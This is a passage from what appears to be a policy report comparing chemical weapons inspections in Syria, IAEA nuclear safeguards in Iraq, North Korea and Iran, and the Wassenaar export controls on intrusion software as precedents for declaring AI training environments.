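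In Syria, inspectors already had much of the access that a challenge inspection offers. A Council decision of September 2013 told them to visit any site that a member state linked to the chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) nevertheless argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later. A request would have forced Syria either to admit inspectors at short notice or to break the treaty openly, but it would still have had to name the site to be inspected.

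The possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter the Syrian government, which kept undeclared weapons for as long as it was in power. This counts against the argument that the power to request such inspections works as a deterrent even though nobody uses it.

### The 2013 declaration

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) describes how a joint OPCW and UN mission oversaw the elimination of the declared programme between October 2013 and September 2014. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW later verified that all of them, and all 27 facilities, had been destroyed. The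 declaration was incomplete, but it led to the removal of a large arsenal during a civil war.

Inspectors began to question the declaration in 2014. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews and found inconsistencies. For example, Syria said one of its plants had never produced chemical weapons, but the OPCW concluded that nerve agent had been made or loaded into munitions there. al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), an article on a website about Arab politics, counted 86 monthly progress reports and more than 20 meetings that had not settled all the questions.

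Meanwhile, people were dying from weapons that Syria was not supposed to have. In April 2020, OPCW investigators blamed Assad's forces for two sarin attacks on the northern town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile left the country. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the government had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or made more since then.

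The Council gave Syria 90 days from July 2020 to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the open questions. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights in the OPCW, including its vote, but this diplomatic penalty did not remove the missing weapons.

### The discoveries of 2026

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW teams back in from March 2025. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the period up to 23 May 2026, Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and over 100 more might have been involved. Of the 26 questions that inspectors had raised since 2014, 19 were still open.

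In August 2025, some former members of the weapons programme told inspectors about an undeclared location, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The same month, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, revealed a second agent. Syrian authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents that month, and another three boxes with more than 7,500 pages in March.

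The US-Israeli war with Iran interrupted the work, and OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March. In early May a team visited several undeclared sites in the northern coastal area and the centre of the country and found dozens of chemical munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW, in a statement carried by Fenix Insight, counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah in 2017, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

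By late May the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. On 4 June, Syria's ambassador to the UN cited 32 visits and more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The visit counts may well be compatible, since inspectors went to some places more than once.

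Syria then corrected its declaration. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, lists the additions as a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and two storage sites. The Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July, DW reported. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

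Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW may have to pause destruction in Syria for lack of money. It is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its dues. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

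### What exposed the false declaration

Inspectors knew that the declaration was unreliable long before anyone found the missing bombs, mainly from technical work. Nerve agents break down into compounds that can persist in soil or on equipment, so a laboratory can sometimes identify an agent years after its owner has removed it. Additives can also help identify the maker. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* describes hexamine, a stabiliser, as a technical signature that linked Assad's forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. Inspectors found hexamine again in May 2026, next to the munitions. Announcing the find, Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, said that it confirmed what his staff had been reporting since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

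But inspectors did not learn from laboratory work where the weapons were. They had the 2013 decision and the same kinds of laboratory tests for a decade while Assad was in power, yet they are not known to have recovered any hidden munitions in that time. Within 18 months of his fall, they had recovered dozens. The new government opened sites, handed over documents and let former weapons experts speak. The end of most of the fighting also made sites easier to reach, but the government's cooperation was probably the decisive change.

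Challenge inspections are most useful when the accuser already knows which site to inspect. Without that knowledge, an inspection under Assad would have been unlikely to find hidden weapons. If, for example, four of 100 suspected sites held weapons, an accuser choosing one at random would have had a 4% chance of picking correctly, and Syria would still have had up to five days before inspectors got inside. A good informant would have made the odds far better.

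Cooperation alone was not enough either, because the new government had not built the weapons and needed the OPCW's records of suspected sites and its laboratories to establish what its predecessor had left behind. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited both the inspectors and the government, while Syria's ambassador stressed the leading role of Syrian experts. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself and that others should check its findings. But the munitions' existence is hard to doubt, since Syria itself declared them and inspectors checked the stock against the new declaration.

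An authority looking for undeclared training environments would have no real equivalent of soil sampling. Deleted software may survive in logs and backups, but a careful developer could erase those too. Former employees and internal documents could in principle provide evidence, as they did in Syria, but there the documents and many of the witnesses became available only after the government that had made the false declaration fell.

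The full extent of Assad's programme may never be known. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. He blames this partly on Israeli air strikes, some of which hit chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Evidence has also gone missing. In January 2026 inspectors visited sites around Aleppo, where someone had removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

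## Nuclear safeguards: from declared facilities to undeclared activity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It learned in Iraq in 1991 how little a correct declaration can prove, more than two decades before the OPCW had the same problem in Syria. Its member states responded by widening their declarations to include research that uses no nuclear material. This is the part of the system most like a declaration of training environments. The older part, which counts uranium and plutonium, works because nobody can copy those materials.

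### Counting declared material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". On request, it can exempt small amounts of material, up to a kilogram in total of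 plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium weighted by its enrichment) and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium.

The state first submits an initial report listing all its nuclear material and a design questionnaire for each facility. The questionnaire describes the layout, the material the plant will handle and the points where operators measure it. Inspectors compare the questionnaire with the building and agree on "strategic points", the places where they can take measurements and follow the flow of material. The state then reports changes in its stock each month, and operators normally measure all the material on site once a year.

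Material accountancy compares those measurements with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. The books say that 50 kilograms should remain, but the stocktake finds 43:

40 + 200 − 190 − 43 = 7 kg

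Inspectors judge how serious missing material is by comparing it with the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that the IAEA cannot rule out being enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The missing 7 kilograms is therefore nearly one significant quantity of plutonium.

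The plant's measurement accuracy also matters. If the errors in the weighings and chemical analyses combine to a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, a gap of 1 or 2 kilograms is ordinary, but a gap of 7 is not. Inspectors would investigate the larger gap by measuring again, looking for a shipment entered wrongly and checking for plutonium stuck in the equipment. Such investigations can take years. In 1994 it emerged that a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 70 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, nearly nine significant quantities. Most of it turned out to be dust and residue in the sealed boxes where machines handled the powder.

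Material accountancy is less able to detect losses at larger plants. The usual benchmark for measurement error at a reprocessing plant is about 1% of the plutonium passing through. For a plant separating 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a yearly balance could easily miss the loss of a single significant quantity. The IAEA relies more on frequent interim balances and continuously running instruments at such plants.

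Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. After measuring a drum of uranium, an inspector closes it with a numbered seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid and nobody has to open the drum. Cameras in tamper-resistant cases serve the same purpose in storage halls and spent-fuel ponds. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors return more often where a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon. The guideline for highly enriched uranium is once a month.

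### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad to count the fuel for its research reactors, and none was ever missing. Meanwhile, Iraq built a separate programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, mostly after Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981. The programme employed thousands of people and separated the isotopes mainly with huge electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s that most experts thought obsolete. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors visited.

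After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspections anywhere in the country. Governments gave the inspectors satellite pictures and a defector's account. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. By then it had made far less than a significant quantity of enriched uranium, but it had built much of the plant it needed to make more.

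The earlier inspections were limited by their scope, not by carelessness. Under INFCIRC/153, routine inspectors could go only to the strategic points of declared facilities, and Iraq's figures at those points were correct. If a state declares 40 kilograms of fuel and inspectors find 40, the balance is zero however much uranium the state keeps elsewhere, because undeclared uranium appears in none of the formula's four terms. More frequent visits and better scales would have confirmed the same figures. Iraq could also produce uranium concentrate domestically, and full accounting begins only once a state has purified uranium enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

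An inspector reading declared training environments would be in the same position if a developer trained its agents on another cluster.

### Special inspections and North Korea

INFCIRC/153 already gave the IAEA one power that reached beyond declared facilities, the special inspection. The IAEA can use it when the information a state has supplied, together with the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors reaffirmed in 1992 that special inspections could include undeclared places. Unlike a challenge inspection, a special inspection does not need an accusing state, because the IAEA's Director General can request it.

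North Korea tested the power almost at once. It brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's laboratories checked this declaration by measuring americium in samples. One isotope of plutonium decays steadily into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several rounds of reprocessing over several years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for reprocessing waste, which North Korea had apparently tried to disguise.

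In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but inspectors never got the access they had requested. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

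Within months, chemical analysis of a few samples had been enough to show that a declaration was false. But the IAEA could only report the refusal, and it is not known to have demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes since. States' reluctance to accuse each other therefore cannot be the only reason that challenge inspections go unused, because special inspections, the nuclear equivalent, do not require one state to accuse another and are rarely used either.

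### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA used its existing authority to make some changes, including one to the rule on new facilities. The original rule only required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a state could legally build an enrichment plant in secret. Iran relied on this rule after an opposition group revealed its plant at Natanz in 2002. Under the replacement, modified Code 3.1, a state must send design information as soon as it decides to build (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

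Other changes needed new law. According to the IAEA, its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 so that inspectors could provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". An additional protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement and considerably expands what the state declares. More than 140 states have brought one into force.

| Subject | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
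|---|---|---|
| Uranium before purification | Exports and imports for nuclear use | Mines and concentration plants as well |
| Buildings | Facilities that hold nuclear material | Every building on the site, with its use |
| Research without nuclear material | Nothing | Description and location |
| Making listed equipment | Nothing | Location and scale of operations |
| Exports of listed equipment | Nothing | Every three months |
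| Future plans | New facilities | General plans for the next ten years |

The most unusual entry covers research. Under the protocol's text, published by the IAEA, a state must provide a general description and the location of fuel-cycle research "not involving nuclear material" that it funds, authorises or controls, or that anyone carries out on its behalf. A laboratory that spins empty centrifuge rotors to see whether they break has no uranium to count, so it had nothing to report under the original system. The state must now declare it. The duty is weaker for private research that the state neither funds nor controls. The state need only make every reasonable effort to find and report such research, and only when it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste.

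The protocol limits this duty to research specifically related to developing a process or system for a step in the fuel cycle, such as enrichment, reactors or reprocessing. It excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as research on medical and farming uses of radioactive materials, on health and environmental effects, and on better maintenance. A state does not have to declare a physicist's theoretical work on how gases behave in a spinning cylinder, but it does have to declare an engineer's work on designing a cylinder to enrich uranium.

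In practice, the state itself is the first to judge the cases in between. The boundary is tolerable in the nuclear field because turning a theory of gas flow into a working plant takes years of engineering. In AI, the step from research to a working system can be very short. To find out whether a new grader teaches a model to plan further ahead, a researcher usually trains a model with it, and the experiment may produce a more capable agent. An exclusion for basic research copied from the protocol could therefore exempt much of what a tool-only rule is meant to cover.

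The equipment entry covers the 15 activities listed in Annex I of the protocol, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, building electromagnetic separators like Iraq's, producing very pure graphite and constructing hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. Most of these products have few customers outside the nuclear industry, so the list is short and affects little of ordinary industry. It would be harder to list 15 kinds of training environment with so few innocent uses.

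### Access and sampling

The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" beyond the strategic points, normally on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha before 1991, that rule would have let them visit the neighbouring buildings.

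The IAEA is not allowed to routinely check every entry in a declaration, and away from nuclear sites it generally needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve before it can seek access. The state usually gets a chance to explain first. It can also insist on managed access, for example to keep inspectors from learning how to build a centrifuge.

Inspectors can take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Handling uranium spreads particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. A state that says it has enriched uranium only to 5% will struggle to explain a particle at 60%. The protocol also allows sampling at places the state has never declared. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means.

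Sampling found uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into the traces, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful.

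### From correct to complete

With the original accounts, inspectors mostly asked whether the declaration was correct. The wider declaration helps them ask whether it is complete, because its entries have to fit together. Suppose a state declares a workshop that has made 500 centrifuge rotors, while its enrichment plants contain 300 centrifuges and its spares store holds 50 rotors:

500 − 300 − 50 = 150 rotors

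They may have broken in testing, in which case the workshop can show inspectors the fragments. If it can't, the IAEA has a reason to look for an undeclared plant, even though it has seen no undeclared uranium. It can also compare the declaration with satellite images, other states' export reports and scientific journals. An article on laser enrichment from an institute missing from the declaration would give it reason to ask why the institute was left out.

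For a state with only a safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes each year that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state that also applies the protocol, it can eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material did. This wider conclusion often takes several years of evaluation, and is still a judgement that inspectors have found no sign of anything hidden.

The extra work is cheap by arms control standards. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the protocol in Iran and monitoring the country's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal would cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from outside its regular budget. But states can decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, applied it provisionally until 2006 and again under the 2015 deal, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA says that until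 Iran resumes, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Iran at the end of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

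Inspectors regained some access and then lost nearly all of it. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspections, and by November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on its programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and inspections stopped. Since then inspectors are known to have visited only the Bushehr power station, in early June and in mid-September. They have not entered any of the facilities damaged in June 2025.

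A memorandum between the United States and Iran briefly raised hopes of inspections in June 2026, when the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said they would go ahead. But a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out visits to the bombed sites before a final agreement, as Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reported. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and their veto power makes Security Council action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

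A declaration is worth very little if inspectors cannot visit the site. Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and the plant has never been inspected. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

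Iran argues that it cannot hold talks on monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections under threat as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that there is no technical obstacle and that inspectors have long been ready, according to Murphy's report from the Board's November meeting (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

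Iran's complaint reflects a real risk of declarations, although Iran has obvious reasons to prefer secrecy and its disputes with inspectors are much older than the bombing. Inspectors use a list of sites to decide where to look, and an attacker could use the same list to find targets. States that expect an attack will be slower to declare their sites, even if they have nothing forbidden to hide.

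### What a gap does to the accounts

The last estimate of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025. It includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 and calculated the rest from operating records. Converted to significant quantities, that is at most

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

which agrees with Grossi's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. By the monthly guideline, inspectors should have checked this material about 17 times between then and the end of November 2026. They have not checked it once.

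The next material balance will have an opening figure and, if inspectors return, a closing one, but no reliable data for the period in between. If inspectors found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain up to 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran could say that bombs burst some of the containers or that the missing material is under rubble. This might be true, and inspectors might never be able to rule it out. In an undamaged plant with working cameras, the same shortfall would be very strong evidence of diversion.

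Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms, Iran could have enriched more uranium in the meantime. They would also have to measure its lower-enriched stocks, which totalled more than eight tonnes in June 2025, to see whether Iran had enriched any of that uranium further. And they would need to know how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA can provide no information on the current number. Nobody outside Iran knows the starting figure needed for a calculation like the one for the 500 rotors, so inspectors cannot do one here.

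South Africa's case shows that inspectors can sometimes reconstruct a secret program's past production. The country joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly making six bombs and dismantling them. The IAEA then used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced, and compared that with what South Africa declared. It found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. But this depended on the government having given up its weapons, kept the records and let inspectors talk to the staff.

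Without such cooperation, the IAEA has to monitor Iran largely by satellite. In early 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to enter the tunnels and check the stock, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

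## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and require licences to export them. In 2013 its members added tools for breaking into computers. Like training environments, these tools are software that people can copy perfectly and rewrite at will. The Arrangement is therefore a useful precedent for writing a list, but it has no international declarations or inspectors, so it is not a useful precedent for checking compliance.

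### A common list and separate licences

The Arrangement succeeded COCOM, through which 17 Western and allied states restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a background page by the American non-profit NTI. Russia joined the new group and is still a member, as are the United States, Ukraine, India and every European Union (EU) state except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members.

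The common list has no legal force until a member writes it into national law. A British company that wants to sell a program to a foreign police force, for example, checks it against the British list and applies for a licence if it is listed. Officials consider the buyer, the country and the likely use, then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. An export control is a licence requirement, not a ban, as Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

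Members have agreed that their laws should cover software transfers "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place", which includes downloads as well as discs sent by post. But customs officers cannot see a download, and the system relies mainly on companies to recognise listed software and apply for a licence. Members exchange some information about exports. For example, an old US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes a commitment by the United States to share what information it can about sales of sensitive items to non-members.

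Export licensing also covers only transfers, whereas a chemical plant above the threshold must be declared even if nothing leaves the site. A company that writes a listed program and runs it in its own country usually has nothing to file, and the same would be true of an AI developer that built its own environments and trained on them in one country.

### Software that the list leaves out

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with a General Software Note, which exempts three kinds of software from most entries:

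- software that retailers sell from stock to anyone, if the buyer can install it without much help from the supplier
- software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on without restriction
- the minimum code that a customer needs to install, run or repair something whose export a government has already approved

Copyright does not count as a restriction, so open-source programs normally qualify as public domain. Encryption software has stricter rules, and only the public-domain exemption applies to it in full.

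The public-domain exemption makes sense for export controls, because requiring a licence to export a program achieves nothing once anyone can download it freely. It would make less sense in a declaration regime, because the authority would want to know what a developer trained its model on even if the environment was public. If a list of training environments copied the Wassenaar note, everything on Prime Intellect's public hub would probably be exempt, and a developer could exempt an environment by posting it there.

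### "Specially designed"

Many entries on the Wassenaar list cover an item only if it was "specially designed" for a stated purpose. Without some such limit, an entry for missile components would cover ordinary screws. The list uses the phrase throughout but doesn't define it. In 2012 only one of the four main export control regimes, the one for missiles, had a definition, according to *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office. The bureau wrote its own definition.

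The American definition uses what the bureau calls "catch and release". It first catches items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the list describes, as well as parts and software for use in or with a listed product. It then releases anything that meets one of several exceptions, such as those for screws and solder, parts that do the same job in an unlisted product already in production, and software written for general use with no particular product in mind.

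The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a garage door opener to illustrate what "specially designed" excludes. One control list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. Someone could wire a garage door opener to a bomb, because it also sends a coded signal that makes another device act. It is still not specially designed for that purpose, because its short range and simple coding fall below what such equipment normally needs.

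In 2012 the bureau wanted a test that did not require anyone to "divine the intentions of the original designer". It only partly succeeded, because several of the exceptions depend on what the developer knew or planned during development. To use those exceptions, the exporter must prove this with documents from that time, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A similar burden of proof could be useful for environments, because a developer may say that it built one only to test finished models.

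### The 2013 entries

During the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and campaigners pressed the British government to restrict such sales. According to Hinck, Britain and France then negotiated the addition of two kinds of technology to the Wassenaar list.

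One is equipment for monitoring internet traffic on the scale of a national network. The other relates to intrusion software, which the list defines by what the code does. A program has to meet both halves of this test:

(avoids detection OR defeats protection) AND (takes or changes data OR diverts a program)

To meet the first half of the definition, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These countermeasures include sandboxing and shuffling the layout of a computer's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is.

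To meet the second half of the definition, the program must either extract or modify data, or change the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions from outside. Many exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) change the execution path in this way.

Spyware that hides from a phone's antivirus software and copies the phone's messages meets both halves of the definition. A backup program also copies data, but it doesn't meet the first half because it doesn't hide. The definition excludes some tools by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and software for tracking lost or stolen equipment.

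Meeting the definition does not make a program subject to control. In their 2013 form, the entries required a licence for these items instead:

| Entry | What needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same purposes |
| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing items in the two entries above |
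| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using any of the items above |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

"Technology" here means specific information, such as designs, manuals or training. The table does not include the spyware installed on a suspect's phone. Access Now, a digital rights group, illustrated this with the catalogues of two European spyware companies, Hacking Team and FinFisher. Their spyware met the definition of intrusion software but would not need a licence, while the software that police used to administer it would.

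John King, a British export control official, explained why the controls cover the operator's console rather than the intrusion software itself in slides published as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, so there is no stable product to describe. If the software were listed, taking any infected device abroad could also violate export controls. For example, a tourist whose phone had picked up spyware would be exporting it without knowing. The console is easier to control because it is a commercial product with a manual, a price and a known seller.

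A list of training environments would follow similar reasoning, since it would cover the means of producing an agent rather than every copy of the finished model. But environments change constantly, and in that respect they resemble the spyware that the drafters decided not to list more than they resemble the consoles.

Unlike the rules for chemicals, the entries for intrusion tools have no threshold, so even one copy sold to one customer needs a licence. By contrast, the Wassenaar list covers most computers only above a certain calculating speed.

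### The American proposal of 2015

The EU has had the entries on its own list since 2015. In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register. The rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder deep inside a system, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It also proposed to remove the exemption for mass-market software and to let officials demand source code from applicants.

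The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many argued that the entries covered far more than the drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program. She proves it by writing a short exploit that gets past the memory protection and makes the program run her own code. The exploit meets the definition of intrusion software, and her unpublished notes on how to write it are arguably technology for developing such software. Under the draft rule, she might have needed a licence to email those notes to the German company so that it could fix the flaw. American law also treats giving controlled technology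 to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so she might have needed another licence to explain the exploit to a foreign colleague in her own office.

Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies similarly complained that the definition covered protective products that "hook" into a system and modify its code. Defensive and offensive programs often do the same things to a computer, and the definition has little to separate them except the phrase "specially designed". *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019), an academic study of the dispute, points out that the entries also implicitly involved vulnerabilities and exploits, which nobody had regulated before.

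Defenders of the entries could answer that the control was much narrower than its critics feared. Intrusion software itself needed no licence and published research was exempt. King's slides from July 2017 put malware samples, bug reports sent to companies that pay for them, and open-source penetration testing tools (which simulate attacks) outside the controls. His only examples of controlled items are commercial penetration testing software and malware toolkits for the police. On this view, much of the damage would have come from American additions such as the loss of the mass-market exemption.

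This answer is only partly convincing. The American additions made the draft much harsher, but the entry on technology for developing intrusion software was in the common text. Researchers should not have to rely on a British official's slides to know that they can report a bug. According to Hinck, human rights and internet freedom groups joined industry in the opposition, although the controls were meant to serve their cause.

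The bureau received far fewer comments on the internet monitoring entry, even though it was in the same draft. To be covered, a system must do all of the following: analyse traffic on a large network, extract and index the contents, search them by personal details such as a name or address, and map a person's contacts. This narrower wording probably spared many makers of ordinary network equipment from having to object. Few companies make the systems it does cover, which also helps to explain the low number of comments.

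### The exemptions of 2017

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft, and in March 2016 it announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. That December, the other members refused even to narrow the wording, but a year later they agreed to three changes.

The entries now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of everything that operates or communicates with it. They no longer cover software that only delivers updates the system's owner or administrator has authorised. The controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

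Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The researcher in Texas can therefore send her notes to the German company. Her position is less clear if she sends them privately to another researcher who isn't involved in the fix. She would be legally safer publishing them to everyone, including attackers, because the public-domain exemption would then apply.

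Members also kept the right to check that people who use the exemptions qualify for them. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, and Hinck doubted that the changes would help legitimate tools used for other kinds of security work.

### The American rule of 2021

The United States adopted the entries in October 2021, nearly eight years after agreeing to them. Its rule depends much more on the customer and the purpose than the 2015 draft did. A new licence exception lets companies export the listed tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, government customers in a longer list of countries, or most private customers in places such as China and Russia. Banks, hospitals and American companies' subsidiaries there can still receive most of the tools.

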